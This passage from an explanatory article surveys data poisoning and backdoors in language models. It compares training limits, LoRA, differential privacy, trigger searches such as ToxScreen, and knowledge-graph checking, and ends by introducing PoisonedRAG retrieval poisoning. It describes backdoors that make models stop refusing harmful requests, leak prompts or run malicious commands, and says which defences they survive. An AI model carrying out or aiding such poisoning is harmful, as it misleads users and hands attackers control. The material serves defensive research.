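Limiting training to two epochs weakened the James Bond attack but did little against the attack that used an inserted sentence. Neither limit lowered the success rate much on a set of news articles where the trigger was a grammatical pattern. Zhu and colleagues think that rewriting a news article to fit the required grammar changes it so much that the model learns the trigger easily.

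The limits still compared well with older defences. ONION, which deletes improbable words, cut the success rate of the attack that used odd trigger words to 10.2%, close to the 7.9% that Zhu and colleagues achieved by limiting training. But when the trigger was a grammatical structure, an inserted sentence or a writing style, ONION left success rates of 82–99.9%. Limiting training cut all three to about 42%, which is much lower but still leaves a working backdoor.

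An attacker can also compensate by planting more examples. In the simple calculation, only the total number of times the model trains on the planted pattern matters, so 50 planted examples over two epochs have the same effect as 10 over ten. Zhu and colleagues found that, under their tightest restriction on parameters, doubling the poison rate from 10% to 20% raised the success rate of the grammatical trigger from 42% to 66%. With odd trigger words, a fivefold increase in the poison rate, from 2.5% to 12.5%, raised the success rate only from 10% to 14%.

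### Low-rank fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheap way to fine-tune a model. The developer freezes a parameter matrix *W* and trains only an addition to it, which is the product of two thin matrices:

new matrix = W + BA

If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers. With a rank of 8, *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, so training adjusts only 16,000. The rank limits the number of independent directions in which training can change the matrix.

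Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary LoRA gave little protection, so they restricted training further by generating all the values in the trainable add-on from one short list of numbers, whose length they varied. With another type of add-on, called an adapter, shortening the list from 32 numbers to 4 cut the success rate of the attack with odd trigger words from 97.2% to 8.1%, while accuracy fell only from 94.5% to 93.7%. This is the best balance of protection and accuracy in any of the capacity experiments, but it applies to the crudest kind of trigger. With the Bible-like style and a LoRA add-on, the attack still succeeded 61% of the time when the list had only one number.

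*Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary LoRA with full fine-tuning on six classification tasks. The main experiments used BERT-large, an older and fairly small language model. LoRA resisted a backdoor better on most of the tasks, by up to 30%. But when the poison was randomly flipped labels, which only make the model worse, LoRA lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning, and the gap grew with the poison rate. Raising the rank made LoRA more resistant to flipped labels but less resistant to the backdoor.

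Liang and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to change the model in a separate direction to leave ordinary inputs unaffected, and a low-rank update has few directions available. Flipped labels change the model in the same directions as the ordinary task, so a low-rank update can't easily separate the two. However, the methods compared differed in learning rate as well as rank. After tuning each method to work well, Liang and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for low-rank LoRA than for full fine-tuning.

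Other kinds of poison get through low-rank training easily. Peng and colleagues planted their false dates and names using LoRA with a rank of 32, and in one study, subliminal learning worked only with LoRA. Many developers use LoRA to save memory, and it may also give them some protection against backdoors, but they shouldn't rely on it for that.

### Smaller and compressed models

Using fewer parameters also limits a model's capacity. In the James Bond experiment, the smallest model was the hardest to poison, so a developer might conclude that a small model is safer.

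Peng and colleagues found the opposite when they altered facts that models already knew. They compared Llama and Qwen models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with versions of 70 or 72 billion. With 200 poison examples, the increase in wrong answers was 37.2% greater in the smaller models for well-known topics, and 63.6% greater for long-tail ones. These differences are relative, so if an attack raised a large model's error rate on a well-known topic by 20 percentage points, it would raise a small model's by about 27.

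Compressed models were also easier to corrupt. Developers compress a model by distillation or by pruning, which removes the parts that seem to contribute little. They used both methods to make Minitron-8B from a 15-billion-parameter model. Poisoning did 17.6% more damage to Minitron-8B than to the original on well-known topics and 25.5% more on long-tail ones. An attacker needed about 30% fewer poison examples to do the same damage to its long-tail facts. When Peng and colleagues cut nine layers out of Qwen2-72B, the resulting model was also more vulnerable than the original. It still had 63 billion parameters, so a low parameter count can't be the whole reason. The researchers attribute the weakness to the loss of redundant copies of facts.

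These results are compatible with the James Bond experiment if larger models learn new associations more easily but are harder to change on facts they already know, as the comparisons of model size suggested. A smaller model may then be less vulnerable to a planted link between a name and praise, but more vulnerable to having a known fact replaced.

The distinction also shows that "reducing capacity" can mean two different things. Using a smaller or compressed model weakens the store of existing facts, while fine-tuning a large model for fewer steps keeps that store and limits only how much the new data can change it. In the toy memory that held Nvidia's founding year, seven pages giving the year as 1990 were enough to displace 1993. With a learning rate ten times lower, it would take 69 pages, but an empty memory would still adopt 1990 after one. Gentle fine-tuning should therefore protect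 best where the poison has to compete with something, such as a stored fact or the hostile words in a text about James Bond, and least against an invented claim on a subject about which the model has no stored facts.

Wan and colleagues describe larger models as overwriting their knowledge faster, which counts against this account. Overriding the negative tone of "this talentless actor" is closer to replacing knowledge than to adding it. But they compared model sizes using "James Bond", a name with a much less fixed tone, so the comparison doesn't show that larger models give up stored knowledge more easily.

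### Why accuracy falls

The loss filter deletes examples on which the model has a high loss, and limits on training leave them only partly learned. Both affect rare examples, whether or not an attacker planted them. Zhu and colleagues showed this on unpoisoned data. They mixed 6,920 film reviews with 464 news articles for the model to sort by topic, and applied the same three limits.

| Limit | Film reviews (common task) | News topics (rare task) |
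|---|---|---|
| List of 32 numbers → 1 number | 94.6% → 92.2% | 95.4% → 71.2% |
| 10 epochs → 1 epoch | 95.0% → 93.7% | 92.8% → 83.9% |
| Learning rate 0.000005 → 0.0000005 | 94.2% → 91.9% | 93.1% → 69.1% |

Accuracy fell by 9 to 24 points on the rare task but by less than 3 on the common one. A developer who tested only the common task would think the defence barely reduced accuracy. The small accuracy losses in the backdoor experiments may be misleading for the same reason, because those tests also measured the task that made up most of the training data.

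Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a theoretical reason why this loss is hard to avoid. He treats a dataset as a mixture of many small groups. For example, photographs labelled "bird" cover many species from many angles. A few groups are common, but many are so rare that the dataset has only one example of each. Some of these single examples represent groups that will appear again when people use the model, while others are outliers or errors that never recur. Nothing in a single example shows which kind it is, so a model can learn the useful ones only by memorising the useless ones as well.

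Feldman defines memorisation by comparing two models, one trained on the whole dataset and one trained without example *i*:

memorisation of i = P(right label for i, trained with i) − P(right label for i, trained without i)

The value is near 1 if the model gets the example right only because it was in the training data. He then proves a lower limit on the cost of not fitting single examples:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × expected number of single examples the model gets wrong

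Here τ is the average frequency of a group, given that it appeared exactly once in the training data. If groups that appear once tend to recur, τ is large and ignoring them substantially reduces accuracy.

Feldman illustrates this with 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 possible groups. The group frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common group is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their groups, and τ is about 0.47 divided by 50,000. With ten equally common labels, a model that ignores these examples has to guess the labels for their groups and is wrong nine times in ten. This adds 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points, to an unavoidable error of about 15%.

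The theory also covers wrong labels. If a mislabelled example belongs to a group with many correct ones, the model can infer the right label from the others, and memorising the error only does harm. It can't do this if the example is the only one in its group. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in machine learning, describes mislabelled examples as statistically indistinguishable during training from useful examples of rare groups. For example, thousands of pages contradict a false founding year for Nvidia, but a false founding year for a small-town bakery may be the only one on the web. A model prevented from learning that false year would also be unable to learn the true year if it appeared there instead.

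Feldman's proof concerns classification, so applying it to the facts in a chatbot is an analogy. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports that experiments on images and language support the theory. It adds that memorisation can lower accuracy when much of the data is wrong, and that it is unclear how well the theoretical settings match typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that limiting memorisation may reduce accuracy on more than the rare examples themselves, because memorising them can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

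### When filtering need not cost accuracy

A filter can remove a lot of data with little loss of accuracy if it selects by subject instead of difficulty, and if the developer doesn't need the subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) wanted models without knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. They had a language model list telltale terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then removed every training document that contained at least two of them. This strong filter discarded 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version used the same rule for the main part, but in the final stage it passed the flagged documents to a trained classifier, which restored nearly half of them.

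O'Brien and colleagues trained some models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered data and others on the original data. The models trained on filtered data learned much less about the unwanted subject, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. These models also resisted further training on the subject, through 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Filtering with the classifier added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

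The loss filter of Wan and colleagues discarded a smaller share of the data, 6.3%, but lowered accuracy by 3.0 points. It removed the hardest examples from every task, which are often the ones a model can still learn most from, whereas the subject filter concentrated its losses in one field, which the tests of unrelated abilities left out. O'Brien and colleagues also had plenty of other text, and they repeated a little of it so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens. Wan and colleagues started with only about 5,000 clean examples.

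This method could stop poison on a subject that a product doesn't need. The developer of a coding assistant could discard all web pages about vaccines, true and false, and lose very little. The method doesn't help the developer of a medical chatbot, who needs that subject and has to tell the true pages from the false ones. It also doesn't protect a model that reads documents when it answers a question, since the filtered models could still use the unwanted information when a prompt contained it.

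### Differential privacy

The limits described so far come without a guarantee. Differential privacy provides one by mathematically bounding the influence of any single training example. Researchers devised it to protect personal data, so that nobody could tell from a finished model whether a particular person's record was in the training set. The same bound means that a single poisoned example can hardly change the model.

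The definition compares training on two datasets that differ in one example. Training must involve some randomness, so each possible outcome has a probability. For every outcome, a training method with privacy level ε has to satisfy

P(outcome, with the example) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome, without the example)

and the same with the two datasets swapped. An outcome can be anything about the finished model, such as giving 1990 as Nvidia's founding year. With ε = 0.1, one example can raise its probability by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.11.

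Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, worked out what this implies for an attacker who controls *k* examples. Changing them one at a time multiplies the limit by e^ε each time, so after *k* changes

P(outcome, with k poison examples) ≤ e^(kε) × P(outcome, without them)

For 100 poison examples and ε = 0.1, the factor is e^10, or about 22,000. An outcome that would otherwise have a probability of 1 in 100,000 could reach 22%. If its probability would otherwise be 1 in 1,000, the limit exceeds 100% and rules out nothing. To keep the factor for 100 examples to 2, a developer would need an ε of about 0.007.

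By the same formula, raising a probability by a factor *F* takes at least (log F) ÷ ε examples, rounded up. With ε = 0.1, doubling a probability takes at least 7 examples, and raising it by a factor of 1,000 takes at least 70.

These are worst cases. Ma and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the whole training set and the training method, but their attacks still did less damage than the formula allows. They conclude that differential privacy seems to protect better than the theory predicts. However, they tested much simpler learners than language models, and the attacks did succeed once the attacker controlled enough examples.

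Developers usually train a neural network with differential privacy by capping the length of each example's gradient and then adding random noise to the total. The cap limits the effect of a single poisoned example, because a surprising falsehood would otherwise produce an unusually large update. But if a hundred poisoned examples all push the model towards the same false year, their capped gradients still add up, while the noise is equally likely to point in any direction. Identical falsehoods do more damage than scattered mistakes for the same reason.

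Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, describe a Google model with 1 billion parameters that went through all of its pretraining in this way. Its privacy level is ε = 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, so a single planted sequence could raise the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to 7.4. The guarantee also contains a small allowance for failure, δ, of about 1 in 10 billion. With such an allowance, the limit for *k* sequences becomes

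e^(kε) × P(outcome, without them) + δ × (e^(kε) − 1) ÷ (e^ε − 1)

For this model, the second part alone exceeds 100% at 13 sequences. With that many or more, the guarantee rules out no outcome, even one that would have been impossible without the poison. One planted document could be enough, because 2,000 tokens fill about two sequences and the developers sampled some documents up to seven times, which makes about 14 sequences.

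The loss in accuracy is large. Sinha and colleagues put the model's general usefulness at about the level of ordinary models from five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy. The scores were much closer on PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects, at 68.0% and 77.4%. Gemma 3 was trained on different data with a newer recipe, so privacy can't account for the whole difference. Still, the larger gap on TriviaQA is what we would expect from Feldman's theory, since trivia questions depend on facts that appear rarely in training data.

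Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested factual accuracy directly in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles written after its original training data ended, then asked it to write articles on the same topics. A program split each answer into separate claims and checked them. For articles about AI, 37.7% of the claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 33.8% after private fine-tuning with ε = 16 and 31.6% with the stricter ε = 8. The model had scored 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so at ε = 8 it had learned nothing measurable about these topics.

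The private models generated false statements in place of the facts they had failed to learn, probably because the noise spreads probability over more of the possible next tokens, including wrong ones. A developer who uses differential privacy to guard against planted falsehoods may therefore get more accidental ones. However, private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage facts learned in pretraining, which fits the idea that gentle fine-tuning leaves stored knowledge intact.

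In a further experiment, Ramesh and colleagues controlled how often each fact appeared. A privately trained model learned a fact only if it recurred several times, and under stricter settings the model did not learn it even at much higher frequencies. The threshold presumably also varies with model size, but these results don't show how. Any such threshold favours the attacker, who can repeat a planted claim as often as necessary, while nobody repeats obscure true facts, such as the founding year of a small-town bakery, just so that a model will learn them.

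### Choosing without knowing whether there is an attack

Some of the defences reduce accuracy much more than others. The attack success rates come from different attacks and models, so only those in the first three rows are directly comparable.

| Defence | Effect on the attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping after 2 epochs instead of 10 (Wan and colleagues) | 92.8% → 21.4% | 4.5 points of accuracy |
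| Learning rate ten times lower (Wan and colleagues) | 92.8% → 29.9% | 8.0 points |
| Discarding the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss (Wan and colleagues) | 92.8% → 35.2% | 3.0 points |
| Tightly restricted adapter, odd trigger words (Zhu and colleagues) | 97.2% → 8.1% | 0.8 points on the common task; a similar limit cost a rare task 24 points |
| Pruning and distillation, known facts (Peng and colleagues) | Damage 18–26% greater | The defence backfires |
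| Removing a whole subject (O'Brien and colleagues) | Not tested on poison | No loss seen elsewhere, but the model loses the subject |
| Differential privacy in pretraining, ε = 2 (Sinha and colleagues) | No guarantee from 13 planted sequences | Usefulness of a model about five years older |

A developer pays the cost in accuracy on every request, but gets the benefit only if someone has poisoned the data and a user's request touches the poison. Early stopping prevented 71.4 wrong answers in every 100 requests that contained the trigger, and caused about 4.5 extra errors in every 100 ordinary requests. It is therefore worthwhile if

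chance of an attack × share of requests affected × relative harm > 0.045 ÷ 0.714 ≈ 0.063

where the relative harm is the number of ordinary errors that would be as bad as one poisoned answer. If all errors are equally bad, early stopping isn't worth it even when an attack is certain, unless more than about 6% of requests contain the trigger. If the chance of an attack is 1% and it affects one request in 1,000, a poisoned answer would have to be as harmful as 6,300 ordinary errors. The corresponding threshold is 0.052 for the loss filter and 0.127 for the lower learning rate.

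No poisoned answer from a program that sorts film reviews is that harmful, but a single one from an agent that can run commands could give an attacker control of a company's computers. Accepting 6,300 slightly worse answers to prevent that might be reasonable. The developer can measure the loss of accuracy before release but has to guess the other numbers. The chance of an attack is the hardest to guess because a successful attack leaves ordinary test scores almost unchanged.

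The calculation also treats all the training data alike. A developer who knows which examples came from strangers could train on those for fewer epochs or at a lower learning rate, and train normally on the rest. The model would then lose accuracy mainly on rare facts that only strangers supply. None of these studies tested that arrangement, and it would fail if poison came from a trusted source.

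## Defences applied after training

Many people download a language model that someone else trained, often with no access to its training data, so it is too late for them to filter the data or limit the training. They can still train the model further to remove the poison, test it for a backdoor, or check its answers before relying on them. None of these defences removes examples from the original training data, so they avoid the main reason filters and capacity limits reduce accuracy. But each has drawbacks, and several work only if the defender already knows something about the attack.

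### What ordinary post-training removes

Developers post-train a model to make it helpful and safe, and this training might also overwrite poison from pretraining. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* was the first study to test this. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. They then trained the models on clean conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers.

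Three of the four attacks still worked after post-training. In the first, a trigger made the models produce gibberish in up to 100% of answers. In the second, a trigger made them repeat their prompt, which could reveal confidential instructions. The third used no trigger. It planted preferences between products and false comparisons, such as California being larger than Texas, and the models still leaned towards the attacker's answers on new questions.

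Post-training stopped the fourth attack, which was meant to make models comply with harmful requests. Poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than clean ones, but the trigger still made many of their answers incoherent, so post-training had not completely erased the attack's effect. The researchers suspect that their models were too weak to write a coherent harmful answer, in which case the same attack might work on a more capable model.

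Only the gibberish attack was also tested at lower poison rates, and it persisted at 0.001%, or about a million tokens. For the other attacks, the evidence of persistence is limited to a rate of 0.1%.

"Survived" here means only that the researchers could still measure an effect. They didn't measure how strong the planted preferences were before post-training, so the result is compatible with Graf and colleagues' 2026 finding that such preferences mostly faded in their larger models. By contrast, the 2026 backdoor that made agents run a malicious command remained effective after longer post-training that included reinforcement learning. Developers do post-training anyway, so it adds no work as a defence, but it is unclear in advance which poison it will remove.

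### More clean training, or clean examples in the prompt

Qiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, tested two defences that don't require the defender to know the trigger. They poisoned four models with 60 examples containing a one-word trigger. On one task, the trigger made the models label negative sentences as positive. The first defence was to train the poisoned model further on clean examples of the same task. The second was to put two clean, correctly answered examples in the prompt before each question, leaving the model unchanged.

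The table shows the share of negative sentences that each model labelled correctly. For the poisoned models, the sentences contained the trigger.

| Model | Never poisoned | Poisoned | Poisoned, two examples in the prompt | Poisoned, then more clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 96.5% | 10.9% | 42.1% | 98.0% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 96.1% | 0.9% | 92.1% | 95.7% |
| Flan-T5, 3 billion | 94.5% | 6.1% | 7.1% | 97.6% |
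| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 96.1% | 2.1% | 6.3% | 98.0% |

Clean training worked well on the sentiment task, although the smaller Llama model labelled only 86.1% of positive sentences correctly, compared with 99.2% for the unpoisoned version. It worked less well on a second task, sorting requests by subject. The trigger had reduced accuracy there from 91–93% to 8–20%, and clean training raised it only to 68–77%. ONION, an older defence that deletes improbable words, did better on the second task, with 85–92% accuracy, but failed on the sentiment task for three of the four models.

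Qiang and colleagues describe both of their defences as effective. That is fair for clean training, but adding examples to the prompt worked well on only one model. The examples require no training, but they make every prompt longer, and the user has to find suitable ones for each task. Clean training takes computing time and requires a trustworthy dataset for the task that the attacker chose. Both tests used a single word as the trigger, and neither included a planted fact.

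### Teaching the model the true facts again

Clean training on other subjects is unlikely to remove a planted fact. Tian and Rizoiu took models that had learned false capitals and trained them for another 2,048 gradient steps on geography that did not mention the affected countries. Answers beginning with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. The associative-memory formula gives no reason to expect recovery, because text about other countries has different keys and barely changes the values stored for the affected countries.

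Training on the true statements, by contrast, corrected the models' answers to direct questions but not the answers used in the capital-city game. The poisoning had replaced every true statement about the affected capitals with a false one. After correction, the models preferred the true capital in 96.4–100% of direct comparisons, so they would have passed an audit based on such questions. In the game, however, the program that relies on the model's answers chose correctly on only 10.8% of boards, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. With clean models given the same correction, it chose correctly on 88.4%.

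Before the attempted correction, the poisoned models scored 81.1–93.5% in the game, so the correction damaged their choices far more than the poison had.

Most of these errors occurred because the models' answers had become almost random. The models answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions for which this was correct and to 49.0% of the others. The planted capitals did not cause most of the errors, since the program picked one on only 25 of 825 boards. Even on questions that put the true and the planted capital in the same group of cities, where believing either would lead to the same answer, the corrected models were right only 39.1% of the time, compared with 86.1% for the corrected clean models.

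To separate the effect of the true statements from that of extra training in general, Tian and Rizoiu calculated a difference between two differences:

Δ = (P_true − P_other) − (C_true − C_other)

P and C are the game scores of models that started out poisoned and clean, respectively. "True" stands for training on the true statements, and "other" for the same amount of training on text that leaves them out. In the three runs, Δ was −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4 percentage points. All three corrected models ended near chance, so the gap must have been smaller in the second run because training on other text also hurt the poisoned model.

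Tian and Rizoiu don't identify the cause, and the result comes from three runs of one model with 1.5 billion parameters. They had planned to test nine combinations of model and subject, but in six the clean models played the game too badly from the start. In two more, some or all of the clean models fell below the required standard during further training, so nobody could separate the effect of the poison from that of the extra training.

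The damage was also much smaller when the false statements had been added beside the true ones. In that case, correction restored the preference for the true capital to 98.8%, and the game score fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%. This is closer to a web crawl, where many pages give the right capital of France. The more damaging case may be closer to an obscure fact that only the attacker has written about.

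Even in the milder case, correction did not fully remove the effect of the poisoning. The log probability of the true capital exceeded that of the planted one by 4.5–5.1 in the corrected poisoned models, compared with 12.9–16.8 in the corrected clean ones. A second attack would presumably need less poison to reverse the answer.

Correcting a model this way does not require discarding any data, but the developer needs a list of the false facts. Finding them may be harder than the training itself. The developer then has to test whether the model can still use the facts, not just state them.

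Putting the true fact in the prompt avoids further changes to the model. In a small pilot on one corrected model, this raised correct choices from 43 of 55 to all 55, while an unrelated fact made almost no difference. Tian and Rizoiu also gave the models trained on false bushfire posts a correct explanation of the police categories. The false claim about arson arrests disappeared from all 12 answers, although three still gave a wrong number of charges. The method may not always work. Hackaday's *Examining the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Data Poisoning* (2025), a secondhand summary, reports that neither later adjustments nor retrieval-augmented generation fixed the poisoned medical models of Alber and colleagues.

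### Erasing small changes to the parameters

Sun and colleagues found a way to erase planted facts without knowing what they are. While fine-tuning PaLM-8B on ordinary instructions with planted paragraphs mixed in, they stopped every 500 steps and compared each parameter with its value 500 steps earlier. They kept the largest 15% of the changes and undid the rest:

new value = old value + change, if the change is among the largest 15%

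new value = old value, otherwise

At the end, they applied the same rule to the total change from fine-tuning. The model could then predict almost none of the planted paragraphs' key words, while its performance on ordinary instructions was largely unaffected. This held whether a planted paragraph appeared once in 800 steps or about once in 25.

The method works because the planted facts and the ordinary task changed the model in almost unrelated directions. Sun and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.88 between two rounds of training on the same planted fact, but 0.003 between training on the planted fact and training on the ordinary task. There were far more ordinary examples, so they probably caused most of the largest changes, and the planted facts caused smaller changes elsewhere.

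This defence is for fine-tuning, because it needs copies of the model saved before and during training on the poisoned data, which someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have. The test also covered only five absurd facts, such as starfish trading on the ocean floor, and measured only whether the model could complete the planted text. The capital game shows that a model can pass a simple test like this and still be affected by the poison.

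It is also unclear whether the method avoids the accuracy loss that capacity limits cause. It discards small changes whatever caused them, and a true fact that appears in only a few examples would probably cause small changes too. Sun and colleagues measured accuracy on the ordinary task, which made up nearly all of the training data, so their results may not show this loss. Zhu and colleagues' limits on training barely reduced accuracy on a common task but greatly reduced it on a rare one.

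A defender who has no earlier copies of the model can try to remove the parts that contain the poison. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this on models with backdoors. Removing half of the attention heads or half of the feed-forward layers, two kinds of component in the network, cut the success rate of a backdoor meant to suppress refusals from about 21% to 10% or 7%. However, the models also lost about a quarter of their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For a backdoor that made answers gloomy, the success rate fell from 46% to about 26%, with a similar loss on MMLU. Removing 90% reduced MMLU scores to the level of guessing, yet gloomy answers became more common than before. Removing components reduced accuracy far more than any of the filters did in the instruction-tuning experiments.

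### Searching for the trigger

A defender who can't remove a backdoor may still be able to detect it and reject the model. ToxScreen is a benchmark for detection methods. Hughes and colleagues built about 800 models with backdoors, starting from six models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, and trained clean versions for comparison. In three of the four kinds of backdoor, a trigger makes the model stop refusing harmful requests, label them as safe, or write in a very negative tone. In the fourth, the model writes negatively about one public figure whenever that person comes up. Most of the models with backdoors had a poison rate of 10%.

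The imagined defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about. They don't have the training data, the trigger or a clean version of the model, and don't know whether the model has a backdoor. This is realistic for an outside auditor of an open-weight model, but not for a customer who can use a commercial model only through its website.

The most successful method was a simple search:

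1. Collect about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary.
2. Insert each one into about 150 test prompts.
3. Count how often the unwanted behaviour appears with each token.
4. Rank the tokens by this rate and examine those at the top.

Searching for the trigger of one behaviour in one model takes about 3.6 million prompts. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, it had a success rate of 97% and ranked first. In some of the misses, the backdoor had barely worked, so the detection rate for effective backdoors was higher than half.

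Hughes and colleagues give examples of false alarms but no overall rate, and some of the examples are discouraging. Many ordinary tokens also made models misbehave. One Qwen model labelled harmful requests as safe in response to 97% of the random tokens, so the trigger's first-place rank there was not meaningful. In another case the trigger ranked 345th, behind hundreds of accidental jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safety training. A high rank shows that a token can bring out the behaviour, but not that anyone planted it. An auditor might reasonably reject a model that is so easy to jailbreak, whatever the cause.

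To tell triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers looked inside the model. They first calculated B, which measures how strongly the model's internal state points in the direction associated with refusing. They then measured how a change in the input, *x*, alters the dependence of B on the parameters, θ:

M = ∂²B ÷ ∂θ∂x

This is a large matrix, and its strength, σ, is the most that it can stretch any input change. When a model refuses normally, σ is large. A planted trigger makes the computation bypass the refusal mechanism, so σ falls. The score for a candidate token is

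ρ = σ with the token ÷ σ without it

Keeping only tokens with a success rate of at least 30% and a ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. This is promising, but the description of the method gives the ρ threshold as 0.70, so 0.80 may have been chosen to suit these results. The filter needs to be tested on new models.

Hughes and colleagues also propose monitoring a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Some backdoors shifted the score by up to 10%, downwards for attacks on refusals and upwards for the negative-tone attack. But they measured these shifts against a clean version of the same model, which the defender in their scenario doesn't have.

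The search had two advantages that a real auditor would lack. The researchers added the planted trigger to the list of candidates, and they inserted every candidate at the position used in the poisoned data. The list was also several times smaller than a modern model's full vocabulary. Longer triggers are even harder to find, since 24,000 tokens form 576 million ordered pairs, and testing each pair on 150 prompts would take about 86 billion prompts. More efficient gradient-based searches never found the planted trigger and produced ordinary jailbreaks instead.

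A backdoor triggered by a concept can be easier to find than one triggered by a fixed phrase. One model had learned to treat various names for Joe Biden as the trigger, but "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the behaviour, up to 97% of the time. An auditor could therefore find the backdoor by testing the name of another president.

A false founding year has no trigger. The closest case in ToxScreen is the model that writes negatively about one public figure. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that a search over tokens can't find this behaviour unless the auditor already suspects who the target is. To find trigger-free poisoning, the auditor would have to ask the model about every fact that an attacker might have changed.

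Testing a model for backdoors doesn't change it, so its accuracy stays the same. But testing requires computation and access to the weights, and auditors reject some clean models by mistake. If the test finds a backdoor, the defender still has to repair or replace the model.

### Checking answers against a trusted source

The defender can also leave the model as it is and check what it writes. Alber and colleagues proposed this for medicine, using a knowledge graph, which is a database of concepts and the relationships between them. One entry might link "insulin" to "diabetes" with the relationship "treats". If a model writes that insulin treats measles, the checker finds no such relationship in the graph and flags the answer.

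*Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparable system called FAITH. A language model first breaks the answer into claims that relate one medical concept to another. The system matches these concepts to entries in the graph, then looks for paths that connect them directly or through other concepts. It scores each claim by the length and kind of path, and combines these scores into one for the whole answer.

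The paths are necessary because no graph lists every true statement directly. A graph may link a drug to an enzyme and the enzyme to a disease without linking the drug to the disease. Zhou and colleagues therefore consider simple look-ups inadequate. But an indirect path can also connect two concepts when the claim about them is false, so the result depends on how well the scoring distinguishes relevant paths from accidental ones.

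In a simulation, Alber and colleagues' checker caught 91.9% of the harmful content that poisoned models produced. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre of Eric Oermann, the neurosurgeon who led the work, the checker runs in nearly real time on consumer hardware and works with any model. It doesn't need the model's weights or training data, so a hospital could use it with a commercial chatbot. It can flag false statements whether they come from poisoning or ordinary hallucination.

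The checker's precision, about 80%, is harder to interpret because it depends on how common harmful answers are. If half of the passages in the test were harmful, the checker must also have flagged about 23% of the harmless ones (0.919 × 0.20 ÷ 0.80). At that rate, if only one answer in 1,000 were harmful in everyday use, the checker would still flag about 23% of all answers, and only about one flag in 250 would be correct. The real test may have had a different mix, but precision in a hospital would almost certainly be lower than in a simulated attack.

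Flagging answers does not reduce the model's accuracy, but if the system withholds every flagged answer, users lose many correct ones. If it shows a warning instead, they may learn to ignore it. A doctor could review the flagged answers, which would be reasonable for a few treatment decisions but expensive for a public chatbot.

Like a fact-checking filter on training data, the method needs a trusted source that covers the claim, so both have trouble with new and obscure facts. The graph must also record the right kind of relationship. In Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiments, a model trained on passages with the correct number but the false wording wrote that 24 people had been "arrested for arson". Police had charged 24 people over allegedly lighting fires, so a check of the number alone would have missed the error.

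Medicine is a favourable case for checking a model's output against a database, because experts have spent decades organising medical knowledge. No comparable database lists the founding years of small-town bakeries, and no database could show whether a chatbot recommends Citroën over Renault because its training data was poisoned.

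## Poisoned documents in retrieval systems

Checking a model's answers against a database works only if the database is accurate. In retrieval-augmented generation, an attacker can target the document collection, and one false document can change the answers of a model trained on clean data. The attack doesn't change the model's parameters, so filters on training data, limits on learning and searches for backdoors can't prevent it.

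### Two conditions for success

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, presented the founding attack of this kind. Their attacker chooses a question and a false answer, and can add a few documents to the collection, but can't read the collection or query the answering model. The attack has to meet two conditions. The retriever must select the planted document when someone asks the question, and the model must give the false answer after reading it. For a single document,

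chance of success = chance that the retriever selects it × chance that the model then adopts its claim

In one example, the attacker wants the model to answer "Tim Cook" when a user asks, "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" The correct answer at the time was Sam Altman.

The retriever scores each document by how closely its embedding matches the question's, and passes the five highest-scoring documents to the model. Suppose the best genuine documents score 0.82, 0.80, 0.77, 0.74 and 0.71. A planted document scoring 0.79 would rank third and push out the one scoring 0.71. The millions of documents on other subjects score lower and don't affect the result. Five planted documents scoring 0.85 would take all five places.

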